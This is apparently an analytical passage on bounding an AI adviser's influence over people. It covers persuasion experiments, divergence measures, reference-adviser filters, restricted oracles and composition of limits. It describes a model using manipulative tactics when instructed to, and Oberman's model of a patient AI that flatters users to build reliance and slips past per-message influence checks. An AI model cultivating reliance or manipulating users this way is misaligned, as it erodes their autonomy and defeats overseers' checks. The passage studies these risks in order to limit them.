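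Most of these studies cover a single session. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen says that influence accumulates with repeated exposure and depends on the user and the context. The institute ran a month-long trial in which 3,500 people talked to AI systems that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Over the month, participants came to seek the AI's company more but enjoy it less, a change that a test after one conversation could not have detected.

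All the outcomes in the table are common. The rarest, cash bail for people whom the algorithm would release, happened in 14.9% of the comparison cases. So these studies provide almost no evidence about grave actions, and researchers cannot ethically test many such actions directly. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements because they could not justify causing real harm. King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

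The results also don't transfer easily between countries. In 22 of 24 comparisons by Akbulut and colleagues, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in the UK or the US. An epsilon estimated in one country could therefore be wrong in another, even for the same AI and question.

Finally, each experiment tested one system with a few sets of instructions. Gausen reports that larger models are more persuasive, and that certain training methods can make small models as persuasive as the largest. Results for GPT-5 mini may therefore understate how much a stronger or specially trained adviser could influence decisions.

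Simulated users would make it easier to try many more answers, but they may respond differently from people and may also change how the AI behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues told the model to manipulate, it used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its responses to simulated users, about twice the rate with real people. Simulations may still help find answers worth testing on real people.

### What one can estimate, and how it can go wrong

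| Quantity | Data | Can one estimate it? | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | Two randomised groups, hundreds of people each | Yes, for a few common options | Too high in small samples; too low if opposite effects cancel |
| KL divergence from P0 | The same | Yes, for a few common options | Too high in small samples; too low if important actions are missing from the data |
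| Max-divergence | Tens of thousands of people or more per group for rare actions | Only for actions common enough to count | Raw ratios can err either way; an audit's certified value is usually too low |
| Share of decisions changed | Each person's decision before and after advice, or two randomised groups | Yes with both decisions; otherwise only a range | Often too low if people have committed to a first decision |
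| Mutual information, few answers and actions | Randomised answers, hundreds of people per answer | Yes | Too high in small samples |
| Mutual information, free text or long records | Randomised answers and assumptions about how people respond | Not without assumptions, if the true value is large | Certified values are too low; other estimates depend on the assumptions |
| Channel capacity and maximal leakage | A randomised trial of every possible answer | Only for the answers tested | Too low if stronger answers exist; too high if researchers pick the best answers by chance |
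| Any divergence from a predicted P0 | Records of advised decisions and a model of unadvised ones | Only as well as the model predicts | Either way |

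## Can a limit on influence be guaranteed, for one answer and for many?

Experiments can give only a lower bound on an AI's influence. An upper bound requires a proof, and nobody can prove much about how people respond to advice. But engineers control the AI's answers, and a limit on those can also limit the AI's influence on decisions.

### Staying close to a reference adviser

Suppose a reference adviser, such as a trusted older model, gives answer m with probability r(m), and the AI gives it with probability q(m). The person then takes action a with probability Pm(a), whichever adviser the answer came from. If no answer is more than e^ε times as likely from the AI as from the reference adviser, then for every action a,

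the sum, over all answers m, of q(m) · Pm(a) ≤ e^ε · the sum, over all answers m, of r(m) · Pm(a).

The left sum is the probability of the action with the AI's advice, and the right sum is its probability with the reference adviser's advice. The one-sided max-divergence between the two decision distributions is therefore at most ε. The proof works for any values of Pm(a), so the limit holds for gullible, stubborn and spiteful people without anyone having to study them first.

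This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the theorem that two distributions cannot become easier to tell apart when both pass through the same further step. Here, that step is the person deciding what to do with the advice. KL divergence and total variation distance also obey the inequality. Harvard University's *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that in privacy, it is the rule that further processing cannot weaken a guarantee.

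Suppose the reference adviser says "B" half the time and the AI says it 60% of the time. The person in the running example then picks B with probability 0.35 under the reference adviser and 0.40 under the AI.

| Divergence between the AI and the reference | In their answers | In the running example's decisions | In the decisions of someone who always obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence, two-sided | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
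| KL divergence | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The argument assumes that people respond to the same answer in the same way, whoever gives it. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that a label alone affects how often people use advice, so this assumption can fail if people know which adviser they are using. The "answer" must also include everything the person sees, such as the reply's tone and speed.

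An engineer could enforce such a limit with a filter. Let q(m) be the probability that the AI gives answer m, and r(m) the probability that the reference adviser does. The system draws an answer from the AI and keeps it with probability 2r(m)/q(m), or always if that ratio is above one. If it rejects the answer, it draws one from the reference adviser instead. No answer can be more than three times as likely under the filter as under the reference adviser, so the one-sided max-divergence is at most ln 3. Language models assign a probability to every text, so the system can compute both r(m) and q(m).

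Two models can give the same advice in very different words. If each word of a 300-word answer adds 0.05 nats to the log ratio, the total is 15 nats, and the filter would keep fewer than one such answer in a million. Comparing only the recommendations, "A" or "B", would avoid this problem, but the guarantee would then cover only people who ignore the rest of the text. It might be better to let the AI choose the recommendation and have the reference adviser write the explanation. The full texts would then diverge exactly as much as the recommendations do, but users would lose any benefit from the AI's own explanations.

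*Behavioural feasible set* calculates how large a KL limit has to be before a model can reverse its usual recommendation. If it normally recommends an option 90% of the time, bringing this down to even odds takes

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats.

For a recommendation made 99% of the time the figure is 1.61 nats, and for 99.9% it is 2.76. A limit just under 0.51 nats would ensure that the AI usually gives the recommendation that the reference adviser gives 90% of the time. This is a fairly weak guarantee, because the AI could give the opposite recommendation almost 50% of the time, up from 10%. A max-divergence limit of 0.51 nats would allow an increase to only about 17%.

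Both limits are relative to what the reference adviser would say to the same prompt. In the paper's experiments, four small language models from 2024 and 2025 answered 20 business dilemmas, 50 times for each wording. One dilemma was whether a company should turn its long-term contractors into employees. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini always recommended this under neutral wording, but only 16% of the time when the prompt added that shareholders were demanding lower costs. If GPT-5 mini were the reference adviser, an AI whose recommendations shifted in the same way would have a divergence of zero.

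### Why the argument fails against silence

If the reference adviser is always silent, r(m) is zero for every answer the AI could write, so the max-divergence and the KL divergence between the AI's answers and silence are infinite, and the total variation distance is 1. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) makes the same point about privacy loss, which is infinite if one distribution allows an outcome that the other excludes. The data-processing inequality still holds, but it no longer limits the AI's influence on decisions. That influence may well be tiny. For example, anyone can tell the answer "it is four o'clock" from silence, but hearing it changes few decisions.

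An AI could satisfy a limit on influence measured against silence by hardly ever answering. If a random draw let through only one answer in a hundred, the total variation distance from silence would be 0.01, and averaged over the draw, nobody's probability of taking any action could change by more than one percentage point. The people who did get an answer could still be influenced completely. Unlike a guarantee measured against a reference adviser, a useful guarantee measured against silence would have to rest on facts about people.

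### A short list of possible answers

The low-bandwidth oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke, which chooses its answer from a fixed list, provides another limit that holds for everybody. If the list has n answers, a random draw gives each one with probability 1/n. The AI can raise that probability to at most 1, a factor of n. By the data-processing inequality, no answer can make any action more than n times as likely as a random answer from the list would. With 32 answers, if a disastrous step follows a random answer one time in a million, it can follow the AI's answer at most 32 times in a million.

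The baseline here is a random answer, so the limit is of little use if the list contains a dangerous answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do serious harm and allowing only shorter ones. In the extreme case, the oracle can say only "yes" or "no". They also advise against questions where giving an answer can make it true, such as which share will rise most, because investors may buy whichever share the oracle names. It is better to ask questions where announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

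### A differentially private oracle

Another proposal, which applies differential privacy to the oracle's output, was entered in the competition announced in *Contest*, a forum post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. It uses the counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. In that case, people would write a message to their past selves, and the oracle would predict that message. But a hostile AI might have taken over by then and written the message, so reading the prediction could be dangerous.

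The entrant's solution was to draw a hundred predicted messages and publish only a noisy statistic about them, such as how many sound panicked. If replacing one message changes the probability of any published result by at most 1%, replacing ten changes it by at most about 10%. Under a looser limit, where ten hostile messages could at most double any result's probability, the hostile AI would have at most one bit of influence over what people read.

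Another participant objected that this would rule out many desirable uses of an oracle, including every question they had submitted, and that counting panicked messages did not seem very useful. The entrant replied that one can make any question private by giving each possible result a probability that shrinks by 1% for every message one would have to change to get it. They conceded that this would completely scramble the text if a person just wanted to read the messages. They also suggested a share-trading strategy that stays profitable even if some of the forecasts are fake, but noted that the traders who assumed the fewest fakes would then win the market.

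I think the objection is right about free text, but the method could work for a choice between two options. Suppose 100 independent advisers vote on A or B, 80 of them choose B, and the system adds random noise to the count before announcing the majority. If the noise is Laplace, which is standard in differential privacy, and is scaled so that ten changed votes can at most double the probability of either result, the system announces B with probability 15/16. An attacker who switches ten votes to A doubles the probability that it announces A from 1/16 to 1/8. By the data-processing inequality, the attacker can also at most double the probability of anything the user does next. This protection requires independent advisers, because a hundred copies of one model would probably all fail together.

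### How limits add up

Suppose a person makes a series of decisions and gets an answer from the AI before each one. The probability of the whole series is the product of each decision's probability given everything that came before it. The log ratios therefore add, which gives the composition rule for max-divergence. The other measures have their own rules.

| Measure | Total over many answers | Condition |
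|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence | At most the sum of the limits | Each limit holds after every possible history |
| Total variation distance | At most the sum of the limits | The same |
| KL divergence | Exactly the sum of the average divergence in each round | The average is over the histories that occur with advice |
| Mutual information | At most the sum | Each decision depends only on its own answer |
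| Channel capacity | Exactly the sum | The same |
| Logarithm of the number of possible answers | Exactly the sum | None |

The condition for mutual information and capacity is hard to meet because people remember earlier answers. Suppose each of two answers is "A" or "B" at random, and someone acts only if the answers agree. Either answer alone has zero mutual information with the action, but the two together determine it, so their joint mutual information with the action is 0.69 nats.

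Armstrong and O'Rourke give a similar warning about short lists. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and the two oracles could cooperate to produce a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider splitting the answer safe only if people can verify and reward the first half before they run the second oracle.

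### A thousand answers

If each of 1,000 answers has a two-sided max-divergence of at most 0.01 nats, simple addition gives a limit of 10 nats for the whole series of decisions. The AI can then change the probability of any given series by a factor of at most about 22,000. Steinke shows that simple addition can't be improved if the limit must cover every possible outcome. But the total reaches 10 nats only if all 1,000 decisions go the way the AI pushed, which is extremely unlikely with such small pushes.

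Advanced composition takes advantage of this by allowing a small tolerance δ. For k answers with the same ε, the limit in Steinke's version is

½ · k · ε² + ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)).

With δ at one in a million, this is 0.05 + 1.66 = 1.71 nats, a factor of about 5.5. An older, looser formula gives 1.76. The first term, 0.05 nats, also limits the total KL divergence, because the average log ratio in each round is at most ε²/2. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most 0.16, so the AI can't change the probability of any pattern of decisions by more than 16 percentage points.

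| | Limit for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| Max-divergence by simple addition | 10 nats |
| Max-divergence by advanced composition, with δ = 0.000001 | 1.71 nats |
| KL divergence | 0.05 nats |

For ten answers a day over a year, advanced composition reduces the earlier cap of 36.5 nats to 3.4. But simple addition gives a better limit for extremely rare actions, because δ dominates the advanced composition bound. If the baseline probability of a disaster is one in a trillion, simple addition's limit of 10 nats keeps it below about one in 45 million, while advanced composition's limit of 1.71 nats allows one in a million.

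Advanced composition also helps little when each answer has much influence. For ten answers with ε = 1, the formula gives 21.6 nats, worse than the 10 nats from simple addition. For 1,000 such answers, it gives 666 nats instead of 1,000, but neither figure meaningfully restricts influence. An adviser that is useful on each occasion will therefore quickly reach any reasonable limit on total influence.

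A separate problem is that small influences on individuals can add up across many people. According to Harvard University lecture notes, ε-differential privacy for one person gives a group of k people the weaker limit of kε. Suppose a million voters each choose between two candidates by a fair coin toss. Setting ε = 0.01 would make advice nearly useless to each voter, but an AI could still raise each voter's probability of choosing one candidate from 50% to about 50.5%. That adds 5,000 expected votes, ten times the standard deviation of the total, so the AI's candidate would almost certainly win.

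### After every possible history

The limit on each answer must hold whatever has happened before, including whatever the AI's earlier answers caused. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, show what goes wrong with limits that hold only on average. They imagine two programs with access to a list of secret yes-or-no records:

1. The first program publishes a very noisy copy of the list, in which each entry is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.
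2. The second program asks the user to guess the whole list. It publishes the true list if the guess is noticeably better than chance, and otherwise publishes nothing.

If the records are random and the list is long, almost nobody could make a good enough guess, so the second program looks safe on its own. But the first program's noisy copy is a good enough guess, so running the two in turn reveals everything.

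Advice can work the same way. Suppose one answer convinces a few users that their doctor is lying to them, and a later answer suggests that they stop taking their medication. An experiment that gave the later answer to ordinary users might find almost no effect, even though that answer could be decisive for users who believed the earlier one. To add up the limits for individual answers, an auditor would have to test each answer on people with every possible history, which isn't feasible in an experiment.

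A limit relative to a reference adviser avoids this problem. At any point in a conversation, an engineer can calculate how likely the AI and the reference adviser are to give each possible next answer. The user's replies depend only on the conversation so far, so their probabilities cancel out of the ratio between the likelihood of a whole conversation with the AI and its likelihood with the reference adviser. The limits on each answer then add up to a limit on how far the user's decisions can differ from those the same user would make with the reference adviser throughout.

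Privacy researchers also use a budget filter, described in Harvard University's lecture. The filter subtracts each query's ε from a fixed total and refuses any query whose ε exceeds the remainder. The limit holds even when people base later queries on earlier results. An AI adviser could keep a similar account for each user and switch to the reference adviser's answers once the budget ran out.

### Answers that increase reliance

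Oberman's model describes what can go wrong when the limit is instead on how much the person follows the advice. The share of behaviour that follows it, ε, now changes over time, so write it as εt in round t. The next state of the world follows the distribution

The result is a weighted average of two outcomes, with weight 1 − εt on what would happen if the person acted alone and weight εt on what would happen if they did as the message directs.

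This makes εt the weight of the advice in a mixture. It is also the largest total variation distance the AI can produce in one round, because the original distribution keeps a weight of 1 − εt.

The AI's messages also change the person's reliance:

εt+1 = (1 − f) · εt + η(mt) · (1 − εt).

Here η(mt) is how strongly message mt cultivates reliance, for example through flattery. The factor 1 − εt is the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, and f is the share of reliance that fades each round. Oberman writes f as δ, but it is unrelated to the tolerance δ. If every message has η = 0.01 and no reliance fades, reliance grows from zero to 0.63 in 100 rounds.

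The AI's reward is the user's approval, and Oberman assumes that people who rely on an AI rate the same answer more highly. Approval therefore includes a bonus of α · εt. In each round, the AI gives either its most helpful answer, with η = 0, or a cultivating answer that earns c less approval now but increases reliance. A reward one round later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1 and measures the AI's patience.

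Starting from zero reliance, one cultivating answer raises later approval by αη in the next round, and by a little less in each round after that if reliance fades. The discounted total is γαη / (1 − γ(1 − f)). This exceeds the cost c only if the AI's patience is above the threshold

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − f)).

For α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no fading, the threshold for γ is 0.909. An AI less patient than this never cultivates reliance, while a more patient one does so until the gain becomes too small, since each cultivating answer adds less reliance than the one before. With γ = 0.95, it stops after 64 rounds, when reliance is about 0.47. With γ = 0.99, it stops after 229 rounds, when reliance is 0.90.

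### Why every message passes the check

Suppose a company certifies at launch that users hardly rely on its AI, and then checks that no message shifts behaviour by more than the current εt. Every message will pass, because εt is the most that any message can shift behaviour at that time. The AI can move the probability of an action by 10 points when reliance is 0.10 and by 47 points when it is 0.47, and both shifts are within the limit at the time. Oberman proves that the launch figure alone cannot guarantee a limit on the eventual loss, because a sufficiently patient AI will exceed any limit short of total loss.

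The result about passing the check is nearly true by definition, because the check's standard rises with the quantity it is meant to limit. A check against a fixed level, say 0.10, would catch the AI when it used its greater influence, but could still miss the build-up of that influence. Oberman points out that a message can cultivate reliance while recommending what the person already planned to do. Such a message doesn't shift the decision, so it passes any check on shifts, however strict.

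### Caps and resets

Oberman analyses two safeguards that don't depend on the conversation. A cap keeps εt below a fixed level, and a reset returns it to a starting level after a fixed number of rounds.

A cap limits the person's worst-case future loss. If the best possible outcome in each round is worth 1 and later rounds are discounted by γ, someone who sticks to their own best plan loses at most cap / (1 − γ)² in total. With a cap of 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 5 out of a possible 10, so even a low cap permits a large loss over a long period.

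A cap does not reverse what has already happened. Suppose the AI repeatedly urges someone to sign an irrevocable contract, and each time there is a 5% chance that they sign. After 100 rounds, the chance that they still haven't signed is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A cap also doesn't remove the AI's incentive to cultivate reliance, unless the cap is too low to leave any room for reliance.

A reset can remove the incentive for cultivation by ending the relationship before the later gains outweigh the initial loss. In Oberman's example, a person chooses each round between a hard, valuable task and an easy alternative. Alone, they would always choose the hard task, but both the helpful and the cultivating answer direct them to the easy one. This calculation uses the same values as before, with γ = 0.95, and assumes that reliance returns to zero after each session. A cultivating answer in the first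 round lowers approval by 0.1 in that round and raises it by 0.01 in each later round.

| Session length | Later rounds | Discounted gain | Cost | Does the AI cultivate reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 14 | 0.097 | 0.1 | No |
| 16 rounds | 15 | 0.102 | 0.1 | Yes |

Influence changes gradually even though the AI's behaviour changes abruptly. In a 16-round session, cultivation is worthwhile only in the first round, and reliance reaches 0.01. In a 50-round session, the AI would cultivate for the first 27 rounds, and reliance would reach 0.24.

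A reset does not protect against an AI that cultivates reliance for some other reason. If each message could have η = 0.1, reliance could reach 0.77 within 15 rounds. In the model, wiping the AI's memory also resets a person's reliance, but the person's habits are not stored in the AI, so they may trust it just as much after the wipe.

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle designs use the shortest possible session. The oracle's reward depends only on the current answer, so it has no reason to use that answer to set up later ones. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, a reader asks whether this just assumes that the AI will behave well. The author replies that designers choose the reward, and can define it and train the oracle one episode at a time. The guarantee therefore depends on the trained system pursuing the reward its designers chose, an assumption that a limit on which answers the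 system can send doesn't need.

### What Oberman's model assumes

The model's main simplification is that it includes only compliance, so it leaves out people who use an answer to make their own plan, like the driver who takes a third road.

Reliance in the model depends on how strongly the messages cultivate it, not on whether the advice was good. Oberman chose this as a worst case, but real users may lose trust after a bad recommendation, which would limit how far an AI could exploit them. The approval bonus is also assumed rather than measured. Without it, the AI gains nothing from reliance and never cultivates it. The model further assumes that the person's goals stay fixed and, as noted earlier, that their unaided skill doesn't fade.

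To show that more reliance always gives the AI more power, Oberman assumes that the AI can recommend anything the person might do anyway. If the AI could say only "do B" but its goal were for the person to choose A, more reliance would work against that goal. The assumption is realistic for a chatbot, which can write almost anything.

The model measures what people could still guarantee themselves if the AI began working against them, so even a benign AI counts as a risk. An AI that always recommends what a person was going to choose does them no harm, but if their reliance on it has reached 0.47, they can guarantee themselves only 53% of what they could alone, because they would follow bad advice 47% of the time if the AI began to give it.

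### Limiting reliance with a reference adviser

A limit relative to a reference adviser can also restrict the growth of reliance, because the data-processing inequality applies to everything the messages cause, including trust. Suppose 2% of the reference adviser's answers cultivate reliance, with η = 0.01, and reliance fades by 0.5% per round. Average reliance is then 0.04 in the long run. If the AI can be at most three times as likely as the reference adviser to give any answer, at most 6% of its answers can cultivate reliance, and average reliance stays below 0.11. Without this limit, an AI could cultivate reliance in every round and raise the average to 0.67.

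This limit can still be useful in this example because old influence fades while new influence arrives. Composition rules have to allow for a person who never forgets anything, so they add up the limits for each answer. For 1,000 answers at ln 3 each, the total is about 1,100 nats, which is too loose to be useful. If reliance didn't fade at all, it would eventually approach 1 even with the reference adviser, and a limit on the difference between the two advisers couldn't prevent that.
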